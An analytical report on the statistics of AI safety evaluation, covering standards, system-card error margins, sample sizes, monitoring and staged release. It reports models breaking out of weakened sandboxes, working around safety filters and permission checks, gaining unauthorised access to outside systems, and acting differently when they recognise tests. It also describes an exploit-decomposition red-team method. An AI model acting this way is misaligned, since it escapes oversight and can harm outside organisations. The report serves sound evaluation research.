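The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published technical reports, which give information but set no requirements, on testing AI systems (TR 29119-11, 2020) and on AI in functional safety (TR 5469, 2024). Functional safety concerns equipment that has to act correctly to prevent harm, such as an automatic shutdown. The testing report discusses systems whose output varies. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers measuring how well AI systems sort things into categories. According to *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to the AI Act, the replacement for TS 4213 will add three other kinds of task, none of which is writing text.

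| Text | Binding? | What it asks about variation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Nothing specific |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | Practices that support reproducible evaluations |
| NIST AI 800-3 | No | Estimates of uncertainty and its sources |
| FDA discussion paper | No | Raises repeatability |
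| ISO/IEC technical reports | No | Discusses testing when output varies |

None of these texts requires a particular number of runs. A fixed number would be hard to justify, because the right number depends on how rare a failure has to be. A rule could instead require developers to publish the number of runs and the upper bound on the failure rate that those runs support.

### What system cards report

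Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, gives several of the details in the rewritten claim. It identifies the final version of the model and reports results with and without the system prompt. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic says it tested without the extra safeguards it uses in production and made the grading deliberately strict. For example, the test flagged answers like one in which the model refused to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely.

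The results tables don't give the number of prompts or runs, or define the "±" beside each rate. If ± marks a 95% margin and the results are independent, the 94.67% (± 0.73%) for Fable 5.1 corresponds to about 3,600 answers, and the 96.34% (± 0.16%) for Claude Opus 5 in the same table corresponds to about 53,000. Either Anthropic collected far fewer answers from the newer model or it calculated the two margins differently.

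Margins of this kind are also unreliable near 100%. On child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends above 100%. Several other models scored 100% with no margin, so a reader can't work out an upper limit on their failure rates without knowing the number of runs.

Tests of whole conversations are smaller. A new test on covert political influence has 10 conversations for each of 16 scenarios, so the 160 results are probably not independent. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% (± 14%) of conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the earlier Mythos 5 did so in 54% (± 14%). Anthropic reasonably calls their overall performance comparable.

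Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a slightly lower score on election integrity as "within the margin of error". The test therefore doesn't establish that the model got worse or that the two models are equally good.

In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz notes that one score in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from earlier in 2026, fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of safe answers, failures became about 18 times as common. But Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the test measures, so it's hard to know how much the fall matters.

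Outside evaluators sometimes test a different version of a model from the one the developer releases. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day the model was released. Its observations dated from September 23 and concerned a snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. METR disclosed this, but a safety case that relied on its findings would still need evidence that the released model behaves the same way as the snapshot.

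A model, even a deterministic one, may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that this awareness appeared to influence a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, and by Opus 5.5 in 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the models' behaviour changed. If a model fails in 1% of runs normally but in only 0.1% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 43% of tests, the measured failure rate will be about 0.6%. More runs would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 1%.

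### Comparing 3.1% with 3.3%

In November 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models would use passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

The formula for comparing pass rates shows how many scenarios it would take to detect a true difference between 3.1% and 3.3%, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate:

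$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.031\times 0.969 + 0.033\times 0.967)}{0.002^2} \approx 121{,}000$$

The test comparing the two models would need 121,000 scenarios for each model. Running both models on the same scenarios would reduce that number, but the test would still need about 63,000 scenarios if about half of each model's failures occurred in scenarios where the other also failed.

With 1,000 scenarios for each model, the difference of 0.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.5 points, so it is too small to justify ranking Mythos 5.2 above Opus 5.5. The improvement over Mythos 5 is much easier to detect, since about 20 scenarios for each model would usually be enough to distinguish 3.1% from 39%.

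### Monitoring in use

Once a product is in use, the company can collect far more runs than any test provides, and the requests come from real users. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate could still mean almost 1,000 cases in 10 million completions, and it includes only the cases the monitor caught.

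A low failure rate over all traffic can also hide a high rate on dangerous requests. Suppose a company finds 10 dangerous answers in 10 million requests, or one in a million. If only 1,000 of those requests were dangerous, the assistant failed on 1% of them. To calculate this rate, the company has to identify the dangerous requests as well as the dangerous answers.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search of logs can miss a serious incident. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in that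 set.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that finds only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones.

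### Staged release and fixed checks

In a staged release, a company first gives a new version to a small share of users. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and the new version fails once in 100,000 requests. If 1% of traffic goes to the new version for a week, it will fail about seven times. A monitor with a 50% chance of detecting each failure has a 97% chance of detecting at least one. A full release would cause about 700 failures in the same week.

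A small release can still miss failures that are rarer or take longer to appear, such as the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle for an hour. The first users may also differ from later ones. With Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limits access by type of user instead of by share of traffic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. This reduces the risk of misuse, but the model's good behaviour with approved security researchers is weak evidence about what criminals could get it to do.

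Fixed checks in ordinary code, such as a limit on payments, apply no matter what the model writes. Content filters are less reliable because most are trained models that make mistakes. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop alone doesn't establish that, since it could come from fewer false alarms, more missed dangers or both.

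When Fable 5.2's filters block a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers biology requests, so a claim about what users receive also has to cover those two models.

The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards in place, using an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions. The attacker got no useful information on any of them. By the 3/n rule, its success rate on similar questions could still be as high as 3%, and a more skilful attacker might do better.

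Other testers split the work of building a software exploit into small, harmless-looking requests and never told Fable 5.1 the goal. Requests that stated the goal were blocked. Six of their ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers succeeded with help from a weaker model, which in three cases assembled the exploit from material Fable 5.1 had provided. A test that judges each answer separately could pass every one of Fable 5.1's answers and miss what the testers built from them.
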